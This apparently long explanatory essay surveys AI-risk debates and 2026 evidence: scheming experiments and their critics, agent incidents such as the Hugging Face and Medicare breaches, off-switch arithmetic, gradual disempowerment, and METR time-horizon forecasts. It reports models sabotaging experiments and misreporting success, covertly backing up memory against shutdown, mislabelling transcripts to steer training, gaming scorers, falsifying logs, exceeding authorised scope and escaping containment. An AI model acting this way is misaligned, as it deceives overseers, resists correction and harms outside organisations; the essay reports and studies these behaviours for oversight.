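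Many of the scenarios give a model one goal and then hint at another, without any theory for distinguishing scheming from confusion. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version in which someone tells a model to recommend dessert A, then tells it that dessert B is better. Nobody would worry about human extinction if the model wavered between the two, yet many of the alarming experiments have the same structure. Their fictional details make the results frightening and also steer the model. The blackmail scenario, for example, closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

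Their last complaint is about words such as "pretending", "willing" and "understand". A language model can play many parts, like an actor. An actor who convincingly improvises the part of a gangster hasn't shown any wish to hurt people.

Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they take the danger of scheming seriously. They don't say that it is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They also concede that their comparison fails in one respect, since chimpanzees weren't becoming much more capable every few months.

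Their criticism is strong against claims about motives and about how common the behaviour is. The comparison with actors is less reassuring, because an actor's gun is fake, while a model's command to delete a file deletes it even if the model is playing a part. Mitchell, who shares most of this scepticism, told Quanta Magazine that a model with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

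### The models of 2026

A later study meets some of these objections. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each main scenario 20 times per model, had another model classify every outcome, and published the transcripts. An auditing program called Petri played the other characters.

In one scenario, the agent works on a fictional research project that will remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. Messages on the company's chat system show that the agent has already objected and that the project lead has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In one of these, it replaced the numbers the experiment needed with zeros, reported a success, and admitted this only when the project lead asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered covertly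 once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs combined, although most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team.

Twenty runs leave wide margins of error. By the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between 34% and 74%, and 0 out of 20 with a rate of up to 16%. These ranges apply only to this scenario, which the team had developed by searching for failures, partly with Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. Nobody told the model to succeed no matter what this time, but the scenario did supply the objection through old messages under the agent's name, so the complaint about role-play still has some force.

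Lynch and colleagues also describe a case that looks a lot like Omohundro's robot. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to do so, Gemini first backed up its memory files in public, and when told to remove that copy, it made a secret one. They give no rate for this behaviour, so for now it is an anecdote.

An AI system that did only the tasks it was given would still be dangerous if dishonest people used it. In a scenario where a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself from investors, DeepSeek V4 altered the records for him in all 20 runs and GPT-5.4 in 17, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In some runs GPT-5.5 disobeyed him and warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop.

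### When a model recognises the test

The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped blackmailing anyone in the company's tests, after training that combined explicit principles with examples of good behaviour. This supports Mueller, because developers found a fault and corrected it through training.

However, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic identified activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to recognising a test, and suppressed it. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario then rose from 0% to about 7%. Suppressing this activity might have had other effects on the model, so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the 0% rate was partly a response to being tested.

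Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it treats an obvious fiction as a cue to act like a villain. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the research scenario might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to show an effect in either direction.

Summerfield and colleagues object to the term "evaluation awareness", which other researchers use when a model can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, they say, without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They are right about the term, but a model can act differently in a test without knowing anything about itself, if it responds to the features that make tests look different from real work. Its test results may then not carry over to real work.

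### One sentence changed

The best-controlled experiment in the 2026 study avoids much of this difficulty. Developers often use one model to judge the behaviour of another. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a mass surveillance system. They asked each judge whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

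The researchers then varied one sentence, which described what the developers would do with the answer. In the standard version, the developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 trials. The rate fell to 16.7% when the sentence said that the label "compliant" would lead to this training instead, and it was 27.8% without the sentence. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the researchers reversed the consequence.

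The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels. Summerfield and colleagues asked for this sort of comparison, which requires no view about what Claude "wants". General suspicion of a test can't easily explain the result, because all the versions looked equally artificial, but the standard sentence may have aroused extra suspicion. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that someone had designed the framing to manipulate its training.

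Some of the errors came from a vague question. When the researchers defined compliance strictly, the Mythos error rate fell to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give any label. When they kept the vague question but added an official option to decline, the Claude models used it most of the time, but under the standard sentence Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%. Models from other companies had far lower error rates in the original version, between 1.1% and 14.4%. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy in general, because the researchers picked issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

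LeCun is right that nobody hardwired a desire for domination into Claude. But Anthropic wants its models to refuse to help with mass surveillance, and this aim carried over into a task where the company needed an honest label. The judges' behaviour conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which forbid it to influence its own training in ways the company hasn't approved. The goal can be described as Claude's own or as a flaw in the goals Anthropic gave it, but either way the false label enters the training data.

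AI companies already use models to check other models' work. Lynch and colleagues point out that if a research agent sabotaged a training run on moral grounds, and the model reviewing the transcript shared its objection, the reviewer might report no problems, leaving the people in charge with no reason to investigate.

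## Could people lose the ability to stop AI systems?

A system that misleads its overseers is much less frightening if they can turn it off. AI runs on chips in particular buildings, and those chips need electricity, cooling, and technicians to replace the ones that fail. Cutting the power stops the system, however intelligent it is and whatever goal it has.

This is one of the better arguments against a takeover, because it holds even if machines surpass us and training gives them goals that nobody wanted. But it assumes that people know where the system is running, realize in time that they should stop it, and can accept the consequences of stopping it.

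### The off switch in three settings

The argument is strongest for a system that runs in one data centre owned by its developer. How much the system can do before it stops depends on a simple sum:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to act.

Shutting down AI agents takes minutes, but noticing a problem and deciding to act can take much longer. If a hypothetical 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 126,000 actions (700 × 180) while staff spent half an hour discussing what to do. An agent with administrator rights could also lock people out of a software switch, though they could still cut the power at the circuit breaker in the basement.

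The argument is weaker if copies of a system are running in many places without permission. Suppose each copy makes b new copies a day on average, and defenders find and remove a share d of all copies each day. After t days, the number of copies is roughly

N = N₀ × (1 + b − d)ᵗ.

If there are 1,000 copies at first and b is 0.10, about 10 copies are left after 90 days when defenders remove 15% a day, compared with about 81,000 when they remove 5% a day. Even if defenders destroyed 99% of the copies at once, the number would recover in about three months if they then went back to removing 5% a day.

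Language models are harder to spread than computer worms, though. A worm fits on any laptop, while a leading model needs a server with several expensive chips. Such servers are far less common, and their owners tend to notice when someone else is using them. A smaller model could run undetected on more machines but would be less capable.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how close models come to copying themselves. Its *RepliBench* study (2025) divided the job into 20 kinds of task, such as obtaining money and computers, stealing a model's weights, and keeping a copy running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds. It could rent servers and copy weights with only simple protection, but it struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December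 2025) put success on such tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023, but the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

Arithmetic supports that caveat. If copying takes four steps and each works 60% of the time, all four work only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). However, an unmonitored agent can keep trying, and these tests predate the models behind the 2026 incidents.

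The third setting is a service that hospitals and banks depend on. Everyone knows where it is running and nobody disputes who may switch it off. Suppose that switching it off for a day costs 1 billion dollars, and that leaving it on during a real emergency would cost 10 billion. Its operators should then act on an alarm only if the chance that it is real exceeds

1 / 10 = 10%.

If more organisations come to rely on the service and a day without it costs 5 billion, the threshold rises to 50%. The switch still works, but its owners have good reasons not to use it. They can lower the threshold again by keeping paper records, a second supplier and staff who remember how to do the work.

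### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think fears of superintelligence confuse capability with power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. A model's capability is what it can do when allowed to try. Its power also depends on the accounts, money, machines and permissions it has, and people normally decide whether to grant them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give a system great power before it had proved reliable in less important work.

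Their remedies come from ordinary engineering. Operators can give each system only the access it needs, monitor it, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. These measures don't require a model with good goals, so people could keep control of it even if developers can't reliably determine what it will pursue.

The distinction between capability and power explains why a model gains no influence by producing a brilliant proof. It is less reassuring in computer security, where a system that is good at finding security holes can use that skill to obtain access nobody gave it, and so gain power on its own.

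### What the agents did in 2026

The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of security exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents got around this isolation with their message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

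They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than steal the answers. Many were stuck on exercises they couldn't solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board.

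Breaking into another company's servers also gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got it, and OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't.

During the main phase of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in, although their written reasoning shows they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. Some refused. One hesitated because its instructions didn't cover a real company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

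The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents could have changed the company's private source code, but that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents did this to fool the scorer rather than people, but people would use the same records to decide whether to stop a run.

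OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

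The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but didn't stop. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model recognised that its target was real and stopped the attack. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated cases.

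AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

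In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to study medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the agency that runs the portal rated the impact as low. The documents behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* also show that everyone involved was slow to react.

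| Incident | Unauthorised activity began | Those running the agents noticed | On the receiving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | Hugging Face caught the attack itself and announced it on 16 July |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 23–24 July | The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | A volunteer refused the malicious code |
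| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | The agency learned of it from an email that OpenAI sent on 10 September |

Almost all of the delay was in noticing the problem. AISI didn't know anything was wrong for three days, then ended every run within about an hour of its alarm. OpenAI began stopping the Hugging Face agents on the day of its alarm, but by then they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. The off switch worked in both cases but didn't prevent the attempts.

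OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't understand the significance of this. They closed some holes, wiped the board, and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to see the signs and to act on them.

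Hugging Face did better, catching and containing the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This supports the view that defenders will keep up. The Medicare case is evidence against that view. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agrees that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't sent its email.

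California sued OpenAI over these incidents on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. None of the four cases above meets the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition of loss of control, because people stopped the agents as soon as they tried. But nobody was in control of the Medicare agent on 19 June in any useful sense, because nobody knew what it was doing.

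### Bad engineering or agents exceeding their authority?

Jordan, LeCun, and Riemer and Peter blamed the Hugging Face attack on bad engineering, and later disclosures added evidence for this. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* finds that monitoring and controls were lacking in every documented case.

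Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, takes the same view. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and calls the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. If so, one company's culture can't be the whole explanation, though the laboratories may share some bad practices.

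Others are more struck by what the agents did once the barriers failed. One of the investigators at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. AISI never told any agent to deceive people. It set up some exercises wrongly, so that they looked unsolvable by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Opus 4.7 reached a real company because of a misconfigured network, but that doesn't explain why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

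These explanations lead to different predictions. If bad engineering is the main cause, incidents should become rarer as companies repair their test environments, even as models improve, and should be much rarer in products that have the full safeguards. If the agents' willingness to exceed their authority matters more, repairs should help for a while, but more capable agents should then find new ways around them. Incidents should also begin to appear in ordinary use.

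The evidence since August fits both. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The error was bad engineering, but OpenAI had been trying unusually hard to avoid such errors. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its own test environments, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

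In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups haven't verified this.

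AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. This supports the engineering explanation, although companies have so far searched mostly their own tests.

The two explanations don't exclude each other, any more than a broken lock excludes a burglar. An incident needs an agent that oversteps and a barrier that fails, so roughly

incidents = runs × chance of overstepping × chance that the barriers fail.

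Better training reduces the second number and better engineering the third, but the number of runs keeps growing, so agents that are safe almost every time can still cause a steady supply of incidents. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of runs. If only one run in ten million led to an incident (another invented figure), a billion runs would still produce a hundred. OpenAI has in fact notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

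The engineering explanation is also less comforting because, if safety depends mainly on containment, every laboratory and contractor must configure that containment correctly every time. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", yet it went unnoticed for weeks.

### The times people did stop

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work in 2026, which counts against the view that competition will make stopping impossible. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training. OpenAI sealed off the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards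 successful attempts, on the newest models it meant to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources to safety at the same time.

After the September escape, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, without internet access. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

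OpenAI has also changed its rules for stopping AI systems. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alarms, the staff on duty have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company eventually wants serious cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. This would remove most of the delay while staff decide, but false alarms would cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

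These are examples of restraint that no court or regulator ordered, and they count against the claim that no company will ever give up time for safety. But they all concern the easiest of the three settings, a developer stopping its own systems in its own data centres. They were also short, and most came after something had gone wrong. Nobody has yet tried to pause for a year while rivals carried on, or to switch off a service that hospitals rely on.

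### Why people hesitate

Stopping AI systems takes money and time. OpenAI says that its safety work after the attack significantly delayed its research, and the search through its old records alone costs more than $500,000 a day. Companies preparing to sell shares don't want the expense or the delay, and companies also face the race with less careful rivals that Joe Benton described.

Testers have their own reason to continue. Switching off filters and allowing internet access makes a test more informative, because a criminal might do the same. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider soon enough. Its agents began to overstep on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had publicly taken responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. But if the tests stopped altogether, people would know less about what the next model can do.

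Uncertainty causes further delay, and the Australian documents show how this happens through steps that almost all look reasonable by themselves. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but waited another 29 days to tell the agency because, Kwon says, it wanted to understand the facts first. It then wrote to an address for tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. The agency's security team spent the following days confirming that the hole existed. Its executives discussed what taking the portal offline would do, then took it offline on the evening of 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

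Nobody's treatment or wages depended on that portal. The executives of a hospital network or a bank would have had much more to discuss.

### Losing control without an incident

Stopping AI systems could also become too disruptive if people gradually hand control to them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why people might be unable to take that control back. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can strike, leave or refuse an order.

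If competition led organisations to replace these people with AI, the people would legally keep their votes and property, but they would lose the leverage that makes others respect those rights. Each loss would make the next more likely. For example, a company that no longer needed workers could spend its profits on influencing the law, and a government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to resist that influence.

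Governments that rely on oil revenue are a rough precedent. They depend less on taxpayers than other governments do, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so citizens don't automatically lose leverage where institutions are already strong.

Another objection is that retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. This is a good point, but their votes count partly because human officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which AI has replaced those people too.

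Another objection is that obedient AI would help people defend themselves. A citizen with an expert adviser should be harder to cheat or ignore. But good advice to each person doesn't end competition that harms everyone. An adviser might correctly tell a firm that it will go bankrupt unless it replaces its staff, and tell every competitor the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt the speed of Kulveit's scenario. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. Slow change gives people time to correct mistakes, if they can still see what they are losing. The incidents of 2026 are almost no evidence for or against the scenario, because they involved agents that broke rules, and the scenario could happen without anyone breaking rules.

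Organisations can at least measure their dependence on AI. A bank or hospital could switch off its AI systems for one planned day and see which services its staff could still provide.

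## How near are such systems?

The sooner much more capable AI arrives, the less time organisations have for such drills. Published forecasts run from early 2027 to mid-century and beyond. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but people also use "near" for very different events.

### What people are dating

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines milestones by what a company would choose. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says a company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Both definitions compare AI working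 alone with people working without AI, so a company could reach either milestone and still want to keep its staff, because people and AI together may do better than AI alone.

AGI is harder to define. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lifland and colleagues ask about the more demanding "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

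The ability to escape control has no standard definition of this kind, and it needn't come last, since an agent only has to beat the people defending against it. Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome from the date when AI is visibly in charge and the date when everyone is dead. The first could pass without anyone noticing. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complaining that some people use "no longer in control" to mean human extinction, while others mean something like gradual disempowerment.

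Many of the loudest disagreements are between people predicting different events. Huang puts the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is for a swarm of agents that could take over much of the internet. LeCun is waiting for a robot that can do what a ten-year-old does, and Lifland is trying to estimate when there will be an automated AI researcher. In principle, all four could be right.

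### METR's time horizons

The most quoted evidence on timing is METR's chart of time horizons. To make it, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original chart combined three sets of tasks, because no single test was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. The easiest set has 66 fragments of programming work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest set has research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

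For each model, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. It may finish in a few minutes, or fail in a few minutes.

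| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The figure in the last row is the least certain. It is based on a new set of tasks that METR introduced in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes it from a report in The Information.

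METR first estimated in 2025 that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In a revision the following January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

Suppose we want to know when a model will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to double

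log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 times.

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach month-long tasks in 24 months, in March 2028. If it doubles every 89 days, that will take about 300 days, until January 2027. The figure for Astra gives a date between the two, around the middle of 2027. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from 16 to 40 hours in about six months, which means it doubled every four and a half months. This is only a rough check, since the tasks have changed and 16 hours was a lower bound.

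People disagree about whether the trend will steepen or flatten. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common argument that it should steepen, because a model that can plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One of his readers replied that a junior programmer who is good at projects lasting weeks can't automatically lead one lasting years. That seems right about people, who need experience to judge a large project, and such experience may be even harder for a model to acquire because its weights are fixed.

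*METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, gives the main reason to expect a slowdown. Much of the faster progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, which began as such a small part of the cost of making a model that companies could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share of their computing power, they can't easily do that again. The post predicted that time horizons would return to their slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027, but that hasn't clearly happened so far.

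### How soft the numbers are

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has also more often had to guess how long the long tasks take instead of timing someone doing them. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR says in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR regards any measurement above 16 hours on those tasks as unreliable.

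The curve also falls slowly, which magnifies small errors. For Opus 4.6, Todd puts the horizon at 80% reliability at one hour, compared with about 12 hours at 50%. Together these imply that b is about 0.56. Now imagine that a model with this curve passes half the tasks of around 12 hours, and that METR then discovers it cheated on some of them, so that its true success rate was 40%. If the slope stays the same, the horizon falls from 12 hours to

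12 × (0.4 / 0.6)^(1/0.56) ≈ 6 hours.

With 31 long tasks, three cheats are enough to do this. Cheating is a concern because a program scores the tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool such a program. METR can read the transcripts and count cheated runs as failures, but only if it detects the cheating.

The same slope explains why the horizon shrinks so much when we demand more reliability. If the curve for Opus 4.6 still holds at 95% reliability, its horizon there is under four minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and that we can't judge dependability from a 50% success rate. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was about four hours. If we start from that figure, the projected date for month-long tasks moves to July 2027 at the fast rate and spring 2029 at the slow one.

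The reliability threshold that matters depends on the milestone. A hospital can't use an agent that fails one time in five without warning, so high reliability matters for how quickly people hand over important work. An attacker who can try a hundred servers may be satisfied with a 50% success rate, or far less.

Some tenfold increases in task length are also harder for AI than others. William Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who wants a halt to frontier training, re-analysed METR's data with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. This can't explain the later pace, because models had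 passed the 30-minute mark by the end of 2024, and the horizon still went from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the next 14 months.

The tasks themselves are the bigger problem. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways they differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small group of people, chosen largely from its own circle, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace workers.

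That goes too far, because a constant error would not change the doubling time. If METR's human testers all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon on the chart would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The same is true of using tidy tasks, if untidiness makes tasks harder by a constant factor. But if the gap between tidy and real work is growing, tidy tasks make the doubling time look shorter than it is for real work. Evidence on whether the gap is growing arrived only this autumn.

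### Measurements since October

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on tasks that called for judgement. METR's researchers graded the new AI evaluations that models designed and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

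In the same week, OpenAI released figures on its agents' everyday research work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the figures, reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. So the 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours in ordinary work at OpenAI, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

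Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Most of the staff credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

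In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data and similar data from Google to argue against the forecasters. He calculates that agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. The OpenAI figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for vague or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Naam finds that projections from METR's chart exceed the real figures by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google, and that the gap is growing. METR expected some gap, perhaps tenfold, because it times generally skilled programmers, who are slower than experts in the particular field.

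This is the best evidence that the chart overstates how near an automated researcher is. Its weak point is the growth rate. OpenAI warns that its staff may hand over different tasks as the models improve. If they hand over harder work each month, the success rate will rise slowly even if the agents improve quickly. The success rate on the longest tasks reported also rose from 13% to 35% in about seven months, which doesn't look like stagnation.

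The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 37 benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on any one set of tasks. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index in its work at the company. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, nearly twice as fast as before the pace changed in spring 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

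Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months, so the index and METR's measure roughly agree. They aren't fully independent, since both rely on tasks with clear answers. The index can help show whether progress is speeding up, but it can't be used to predict when an automated researcher will arrive, because nobody knows what score one would get.

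Companies also set their own thresholds. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI has rated "High" for AI self-improvement. The rating concerns help with research and doesn't imply that the model could replace the researchers.

### The forecasts

In April and May 2026, FRI surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter a forecast. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simplified model with eight parameters, which METR published in February. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, gave his estimate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025.

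| Forecast | Event | Date | Sample or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
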